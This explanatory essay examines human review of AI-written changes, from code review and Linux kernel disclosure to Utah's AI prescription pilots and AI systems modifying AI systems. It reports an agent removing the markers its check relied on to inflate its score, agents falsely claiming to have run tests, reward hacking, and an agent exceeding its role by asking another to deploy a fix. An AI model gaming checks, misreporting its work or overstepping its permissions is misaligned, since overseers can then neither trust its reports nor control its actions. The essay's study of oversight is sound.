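Senior engineers would also have more to read. Suppose one of them has five hours a week to review 20 changes by junior colleagues, or 15 minutes for each. If the number of changes rises by 36%, as pull requests did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, each change gets about 11 minutes. Amazon had also laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that PC Gamer repeats. If they included senior engineers, those who remained would have even less time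 for each change.

A second signature has some effect even if the senior engineer learns nothing new from the request. Junior engineers may check their work more carefully before showing it to somebody whose opinion matters to them, and a senior colleague can refuse a change more easily than a peer can. These benefits would probably shrink as the requests became routine. They would last longer if each request included the AI tool's advice and its source, so that the senior engineer could use their knowledge to assess it.

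Amazon's explanation of the incident is that its systems allowed one team's error to have a broader effect than it should have. This suggests a different remedy, which is to limit how far a single change can spread. Such a limit would contain mistakes of every kind, including those a senior engineer had approved.

### The Linux kernel's signature

A special rule for AI-assisted changes works only if people disclose that they used AI. In its documentation, the Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to any patch (a packaged change) written with AI help. The line should name the agent and its model version.

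The Linux kernel's policy came out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The document appeared with Linux 7.0.

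Contributors use the "Signed-off-by" line, unlike the disclosure, to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a declaration about where the code came from and their right to submit it under the kernel's licence. The Linux kernel project reserves the line for humans so that a person has vouched for the code if it turns out to belong to somebody else.

The certificate is about the code's origin, so a contributor can truthfully sign it for a patch full of mistakes, even without doing the review that the project also requires. Suppose two contributors each have an AI agent write 50 patches, and five in each set contain a fault. One contributor reads all 50 and corrects four of the faults, while the other reads none. Both sign and submit every patch, so the project receives one faulty patch from the first and five from the second, with the same signature line on each contributor's patches.

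The signature may improve the code indirectly, by giving contributors who care about their reputation a reason to review the agent's work. When a fault is found, maintainers can see who signed the patch, and they may examine that person's next submission more closely or ignore it. This incentive depends on someone finding the fault and tracing it to the patch, which may take years for a rare bug.

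Even the declaration about origin is harder to make for AI-written code. A model can reproduce code from its training data that has an incompatible licence, and the contributor may not recognise it even after reading every line carefully. Under the rule, the contributor still accepts full responsibility for the problem, without having the information to prevent it.

Most of the new work falls on contributors, who must review the agent's code before they send it. Maintainers still have to judge the patches. The disclosure line could help maintainers later, for example if they learned that one version of a model often made a particular mistake and needed to find its other patches. It would be less reliable for comparing AI-assisted patches with the rest, because careful people are probably more likely to disclose their tools, which would make AI-assisted code look better than it is.

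### Utah's AI prescriptions

Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state wants to find out whether such services could be beneficial. He mentioned long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers.

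The plan reduces human review in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for roughly the next 500, and then checks only a sample. The details differ between ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's description, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

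| Stage | Nolla's description in ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | A physician approves every prescription |
| Next 500 patients or so | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
| Later patients | Monthly review of a 10% sample, and of every escalation or side effect | Weekly review of a sample |

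In both versions, the approval requirement ends after the first 100 patients. A physician who reviews a case later can still tell the patient to stop using an unsuitable cream, which makes acne a sensible condition for the experiment. The delay matters more if the AI has mistaken another condition for acne.

To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state, according to ABC News. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

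A serious weakness of the agreement target is that careless review makes it easier for the company to meet it and move on. A physician who approved every prescription without looking would produce 100% agreement. To avoid this, physicians could choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. In the published descriptions, they review prescriptions the AI has already written, which leaves room for automation bias.

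A hundred patients are also too few to prove much, even if every prescription is right. Let e be the AI's true error rate, and suppose that an error in one case does not make an error in another more likely. The chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is then:

(1 − e)^100

If the AI gets 1% of prescriptions wrong, the chance of a flawless first stage is about 37%. That chance drops to 5% only when the error rate, e, reaches 2.95%. After a flawless first stage, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%, or 300 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients.

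For larger numbers of cases, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of error-free cases, so 500 error-free cases give a bound of 0.6% and about 3,000 give 0.1%.

These bounds assume that the physicians notice every error. In the study of the CORA system, physicians in dermatology caught only about a third of the AI's mistakes on exam questions. If Nolla's physicians did no better, the error rate could still be almost 9% after one physician found nothing wrong in 100 cases. Two physicians who judged separately would together catch about 56% of the errors, which would lower the bound to about 5%. The disagreement over whether one or two physicians approve each prescription therefore matters.

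Nolla can meet the agreement target without a flawless first stage. If physicians disagreed with five of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. Many disagreements will not be errors, because good dermatologists may prefer different creams. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure does not separate differences in preference from dangerous mistakes.

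Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the first 100 patients. If independent experts checked the AI's answers, those cases could reveal far more about its ordinary mistakes than the 100 patients could. Live patients can expose problems the earlier cases may have missed, such as people photographing themselves in poor light or leaving out a medicine they take.

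Looser review is justified only while the earlier evidence still applies to the system in use. If Nolla changes the model or extends it to teenagers, which Fadul hopes to do, the physicians' approvals of earlier cases become much weaker evidence. The later checks also have to be large enough to reveal a decline. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a random 10% sample would contain one of them on average, and none in about a third of months. The remaining errors would reach a physician only if the patient reported a problem or the system escalated the case.

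Nolla's physicians do most of the reviewing, so the company saves their time when it moves to the next stage. Fadul is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the people who judge the AI are not independent of the company that sells it. But Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its service and forbids user terms that limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. This makes it harder to shift liability onto the reviewing physician. The state also receives monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed.

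There is more experience with Doctronic, another company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone in that class, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore. If all 250 were right, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be about 1.2%. Counting each class separately also prevents good results with one kind of drug from hiding errors with another.

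Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorised every request. The update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents by then, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

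The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than a fixed 95% because it allows for cases where competent clinicians differ, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the AI and the clinicians share. The slides also list outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot, which would let the state decide whether to loosen the review without relying on the company's own figures.

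## When the proposed change is to an AI system

Nolla may one day replace the model behind its prescriptions. AI developers often change their models, and AI systems now write many of those changes. The people who sign off on them have a problem that most software reviewers don't, because they most need to judge how the finished model behaves, and that model may not exist yet.

### What AI systems now change

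By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also asks each new release of Claude to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude made the program about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

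An agent might propose at least six kinds of change to an AI system. The examples here are invented, but each edit looks reasonable.

| What changes | Example of an edit | Fault that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, which adjusts the model | Process more examples at once to save time | The finished model is worse at rare tasks |
| Data filters, which select what the model learns from | Drop documents with many spelling mistakes | The model understands some dialects badly |
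| Reward functions, which score answers during training | Give extra points for citing a source | The model invents sources |
| Tests, which measure the finished model | Remove questions with disputed answers | The test no longer covers a known weakness |
| Instructions, which the model reads before a task | Tell the agent to finish without asking questions | The agent guesses what the user wanted |
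| Monitoring or permission settings | Let the agent install software without a prompt | The agent installs a malicious package |

Agents can also rewrite themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces how later researchers replaced the proof with experiments. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice, so its system relies on test scores.

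The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, built on a language model that stays fixed. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

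After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Its improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. Nobody had to approve a new agent before it joined the archive. The researchers monitored the changes, kept a full record of them and ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect.

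Zhang and colleagues did not let their system change the procedure for choosing agents. Some newer systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. A person who reviews that agent's work at the pull request would see it only after the agent had used the changed tools.

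### Why reading the edit reveals less

A reviewer of the checkout fix can follow the code and work out what happens when a payment fails. Suppose instead that an agent edits a reward function so that a coding model, which used to earn partial credit, earns points only when its program passes every test. The edit is three lines long and sounds sensible. But over many thousands of attempts, the model may learn to earn the points by writing programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. A reviewer might guess that this could happen but cannot tell from the three lines whether it will.

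Even a change to an agent's tools can have very different effects with different models. Zhang and colleagues ran the code of their best SWE-bench agent with two models it had not used before. Compared with the original code, the new code raised the share of tasks solved from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23% to 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The edits were identical, so a reviewer who had only read them could not have known which result to expect.

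A trial run helps, but it may include too few tasks to be reliable. An agent that solves 40% of tasks in the long run would score between about 28% and 52% on most random samples of 60 tasks. With 200 tasks, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. A change that makes an agent a few points worse could easily look like an improvement.

A change's immediate result can also be a poor guide to what later changes will build on it. Two of the changes in the best agent's ancestry lowered the score at first, so a reviewer who rejected every drop in performance would have blocked the development path that led to that agent. A harmless-looking change could also become the basis for a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out important properties such as safety, the process could amplify misalignment, a mismatch with what people intend, over successive generations.

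Results from small models may not hold for large ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Someone asked to approve the agents' method for a real training run could not have known from the experiment, excellent as it was, whether the method would work.

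The human reviewer may also rely on the same kind of system that proposed the change. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but another Claude model judged success. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes several review agents with narrow assignments and argues that they do not share biases and blind spots. Separate assignments probably help, but extra reviewers add little if they all miss the same faults. Agents built on one model have a common source of mistakes, and Clinton gives no figures on how often they miss the same faults.

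A reviewer who could read the agent's reasoning might at least learn why it made an edit. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Without that reasoning, someone reviewing the edit to the reward function might see only the three changed lines and a tidy description, not the alternatives the agent considered or the side effects it expected.

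### A higher score from a broken check

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a change that made its own test results misleading. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not. For example, an agent might write that a program's tests had passed when it had not run them. Later in the task, the agent could read this false record and carry on as if the code worked.

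The researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, and scored each new agent with a check that relied on markers in the agent's records of tool use. Some agents found real improvements. One removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect false claims, so the agent got a high score without fixing the problem.

A person who had to approve that edit using only the changed lines and the new score would see the agent deleting some record-keeping code, which programmers often do when they tidy up. They would also see a higher score, indicating fewer false claims. The score rose because the edit had damaged the check, but the two pieces of evidence would seem to support each other.

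The deleted lines would have given the reviewer a reason to distrust the score, but only if the reviewer knew that the check depended on the markers. An independent record of which tools had run, kept where the agent could not edit it, would have been better. If an agent claims to have run the tests twelve times and the record shows nine runs, three of the claimed runs did not happen, whatever the score is. With such a record, the reviewer would not need to understand every edit or guess what the agent was trying to do.

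Zhang and colleagues found the problem because they kept and inspected the history of each agent's changes. They reviewed the edit after it was made, but still in time, because the agents were in a sandbox and the researchers did not deploy them. The same edit in a company's training system could have influenced many later decisions before anyone looked. This one experiment shows that this kind of failure occurs, but not how often. The failure was also easier to spot because the researchers had told the agent not to touch the markers. A reviewer of an ordinary pull request may have no such rule to check against.

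### What developers disclose about human review

Anthropic no longer has a person read every change in detail. Clinton says that the company sorts its code by risk, lets AI agents review much of it, and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases require strict human approval. For the rest, people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

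Clinton also writes that engineers focus on directing the work and "owning final approval". An engineer can give that approval without having read the code. Whether a person examines an agent's edit to a reward function depends on which codebases Anthropic treats as critical, and Clinton does not name them.

Automated review can find faults that people missed. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. The sample includes only bugs that got past the checks in use at the time and were serious enough to cause an incident on the website, so this third is not a general catch rate. A training change that makes a model slightly more likely to mislead people might never cause such an incident.

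Clinton describes a case in which human sign-off changed the outcome. Anthropic had an agent that investigated technical failures and could write reports, post messages and read logs, but could not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, on its own initiative, to deploy a fix. A human review gate caught the request. The agent had gone beyond its role, whether or not the fix itself was sound. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what agents can access and do, including through other agents, because instructions and assumptions about a model's abilities are not enough. We can't infer from this one case how many similar requests people approved.

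Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) classes pull request reviews as "blocking interventions", separate from later monitoring. In Baum and Laux's terms, these reviews are a gate. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a Claude model performs them, and infers that humans no longer do most internal code reviews. Each week, people examine about 50 of the most worrying records of agents' work, after automated systems have filtered them. This may be a good use of limited attention, but these people are investigating what agents have already done rather than approving changes in advance.

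The report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. This review may have some value, since Thezvi notes that Claude raised one of his own concerns, about whether alignment tests remain reliable when developers know what the tests will measure. But a model with a hidden flaw might miss evidence of that flaw, so its review cannot replace an independent one.

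Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the low risk is poor evidence that review at Anthropic works, and the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

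Their review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much more access for a second project on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. A faster pace would give reviewers more changes to judge and less time to learn from the previous ones. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration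 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, out of concern that it could help other AI developers move faster.

OpenAI's published account is mainly about detecting problems once agents are at work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response:

1. Probes examine activity inside the model.
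2. Another model reviews what the agent did.
3. An investigative agent looks into suspicious cases.
4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People respond to what the system has found.

The system covers every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Training continues unless somebody intervenes, so the people at the end of the process decide whether to stop it. They can prevent harm if the four automated layers alert them early enough. But they see only what those layers pass on, so they cannot catch a fault that all four missed.

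In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued for a gate, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Approving a whole run makes sense when the danger lies in what a model learns, because the reviewer can look at the model's behaviour so far as well as the edited lines. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The documentation would also have little effect if the person receiving it could not stop an expensive run already under way.

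### Approving changes in advance

When the edited lines reveal little about a change's effects, a regulator can instead approve how changes will be tested. In 2022 the US Congress added section 515C to the main federal law on medical devices, allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance on medical AI, a plan should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make changes that follow it without applying again.

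Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanners. The company can release a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans it never uses for training. The plan does not cover using the software on children if the FDA has authorised it only for adults.

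The FDA's reviewers can examine this test carefully before anyone is waiting to release a particular version. They can also prohibit changes to the test. Under such a plan, an agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have broken the protocol, and its high score would not have counted.

One objection is that the FDA approves changes it has not seen, which the company then tests. Even an honest company can pass a version that is too weak if it tests enough of them. If each weak version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tests 20, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent. Small losses can also add up. If the rule allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking it. A plan can guard against both problems by limiting the number of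 attempts and comparing every version with the original.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. A system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

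This definition sensibly ignores the size of the edit, since changing one line of a reward function could be substantial and tidying 10,000 lines might not be. But a provider may have to test a change thoroughly to find out whether it needs a new assessment. The exemption also gives providers a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as possible. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so the same company can write the plan and approve it. Under the FDA's procedure, someone outside the company at least reviews the plan.

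Neither the FDA plan nor the AI Act's rule on substantial modification was designed for the research that produces a new frontier model. The FDA plan works best when a device has a fixed purpose and a good test already exists. A developer could use the same method for edits that speed up training code without altering its results, because a test can compare the results before and after. Writing a test in advance is much harder when a change is meant to give a model abilities that no earlier model had. The AI Act's rule applies too late for such research, since it covers changes made after a system is on the market or in use.

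### A wait before a stronger model helps build the next

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation that includes a rule about who writes changes to AI systems (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The rule is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for internal AI research. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with the models' abilities.

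Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it during those days for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

Such a wait could give the people who sign off on AI-written research code time to study the new model's typical mistakes before it starts proposing changes to its successor. Without the wait, a model that writes better code than the last one can start proposing changes almost as soon as it arrives.

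Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on one forecast of how AI progress speeds up. They also measure the delay to superintelligence, and a reviewer would benefit from extra time with each new AI model even if that date hardly moved.

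Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

The disagreement is partly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international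 agreement. If Lifland is right, reviewers could spend 90 days on each model and still lack the methods to tell whether it was safe.

People would also argue about what the rule covers. A company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. Safety and capability research overlap too. For example, a new model might write a better test for deception during the wait, which the company could then use to train a more capable successor.

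What happens at the end of the wait matters as much as its length. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would give the government power to block risky training. Anthropic already reviews its models before wide internal use, and it first gave its most capable unreleased model to a limited group with better controls. But thezvi reports that this review is much shorter than the one for a public release, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Two extra weeks could improve that evidence considerably. But if testers find a serious problem on day 13, someone needs the authority to extend the wait. Otherwise, the model can start work on its successor two days later.

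## Measures meant to make review effective

A waiting period gives reviewers more time, but people also miss faults when they have plenty of time. Other measures address reviewers' attention, their independence from the AI system and from colleagues, the information they see, or their authority to refuse. Researchers have tested few of these measures on changes proposed by AI systems. Much of the evidence comes from people searching X-rays, medical images or letters on a screen.

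| Measure | Evidence from AI-proposed changes | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Send people fewer, riskier items | A simulation, and one experiment with no clear gain | Doctors sharing cases with software |
| Keep changes small | One experiment on complexity, not size | None known |
| Rotate reviewers, enforce breaks | None known | Radiology records |
| Plant errors | Good for measuring catch rates; untested for raising them | Laboratory searches, airport screening |
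| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | None known | Experiments with mixed results |
| Ask questions about the AI's plan | One experiment with no clear gain | None known |
| Add a second reviewer | Little gain from adding a person to a classifier | Laboratory searches with mixed results |
| Review plans, or show effects | Usage records, but no direct comparison | None known |
| State who wrote and who owns the change | Experiments with mixed results | None known |
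| Prove code correct | Proofs exist; people judge small specifications poorly | None known |
| Protect refusals, drop output targets | Proposals only | Reports from workplaces |

### Fewer, smaller and riskier items

Turan's capacity model predicts that tired reviewers catch more bad proposals if a good filter sends them fewer to review. Yan's experiment came closest to testing this with people. The group whose actions an AI model filtered did no better than the group that decided on all 18 actions. But 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who answers hundreds of prompts.

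In their position paper, which proposes measures without testing them, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person the whole batch. For example, an agent might rename a customer field in 30 files but miss the billing code. Thirty separate prompts would be tedious, and none would reveal the omission. A reviewer who sees all the edits together can notice it, but might overlook a new refund rule in the middle of the batch, so each batch should have only one purpose.

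In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex, which indirectly supports keeping changes small. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also said that limited size helps them trust an AI-written pull request. However, an agent can divide a harmful change into parts that each look harmless, so someone still has to consider the parts together.

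Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. The breast-screening specialists who took breaks when they wanted kept finding cancers at the same rate over 200 cases. But rest can only bring reviewers back to their best, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even while fresh. Rotation can replace a tired reviewer who knows the code with a fresh one who doesn't, unless the team has trained both on it.

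### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Professionals showed no detectable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

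The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. If 2% of images contain a target, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A coding tool that shows a green tick after every harmless approval might have a similar effect, though this is a guess. Finding a fault in code takes reasoning as well as looking, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

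Several obvious remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tested measures such as having people search in pairs or answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help either. A forced delay can prevent hasty button presses in easy searches, but it did not reduce misses in difficult ones. Disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds is therefore unlikely to help much.

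This research is another argument for filtering. If 3 of 100 proposals are bad and a filter passes 20 to the reviewer, including all three bad ones, bad proposals rise from 3% to 15% of what the reviewer sees.

### Planted errors

An organisation can also plant faults so that reviewers encounter them more often. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real searches. When the researchers added planted Ts and told the students afterwards where those had been, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, planting raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

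The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When people were looking for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that planting drew people's gaze towards shapes like those planted most often, which may explain the result. A software team that plants only leaked passwords may get reviewers who are good at spotting passwords but no better at noticing a wrong refund.

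Airports have planted threats for decades. Threat image projection works like this:

1. The system merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
2. The security officer decides whether the bag contains a threat.
3. If the officer reports the planted threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test.
4. The system records each hit and miss, and the airport calculates the officer's hit rate.

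Under EU rules, airport security officers who find too few of the fake threats planted in X-ray images of baggage must retrain and pass a test before screening again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the European airport in that study, officers found 88% of the planted threats.

That 88% may overstate how many real weapons the officers would find, because an officer can score well by learning to recognize fake images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to judge 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% of the airport's test images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag.

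Collecting the results has been difficult too. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US airport security agency, was not yet using the system but planned to activate it fully, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*. In its 2016 report *Aviation Security*, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not use the scores to describe national trends because TSA could not supply them for every airport. GAO blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. Officers with low monthly scores still had to retrain, but TSA could make only limited use of the data to improve training nationally.

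Planted errors work well for measuring how people review AI agents' work. Anthropic used one in its experiment with Claude Code, and Dissanayake and colleagues used several in theirs. Neither experiment tested whether planting errors in everyday work makes reviewers catch more real errors. Participants in the Dissanayake study did fix more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed, but practice may explain part of the improvement.

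A planted bug can reach customers if the reviewer misses it, a risk that a planted bomb image doesn't carry. Anthropic avoided this risk by changing only the text on the screen. A team that plants bugs in pull requests needs an automatic block that stops them from merging.

Estimating how often reviewers catch errors also requires planting enough of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Few reviewers could check 100 extra proposals a month, so most teams would have to combine results across reviewers or over a long period.

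Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that tracking missed errors is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to reject anything doubtful, so the test should include sound proposals and count how many are wrongly rejected.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's

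In some designs, reviewers must give their own decision before they see the AI system's recommendation. In others, the recommendation is withheld for a time. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept a recommendation. A reviewer who has already written down an answer may more easily notice when the AI system's answer differs.

The best-known test is an experiment on meals by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. When the AI system was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people who saw its recommendation with an explanation picked the right one 8% of the time. The cognitive forcing groups did so 27% of the time, and people who answered the same questions without AI did so 49% of the time. Forcing therefore undid less than half of the harm from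 wrong advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing groups did about as well as the groups with explanations.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues had also found larger benefits for people who do enjoy it, so forcing designs may be least effective for the reviewers who need them most.

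In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to approving an agent's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

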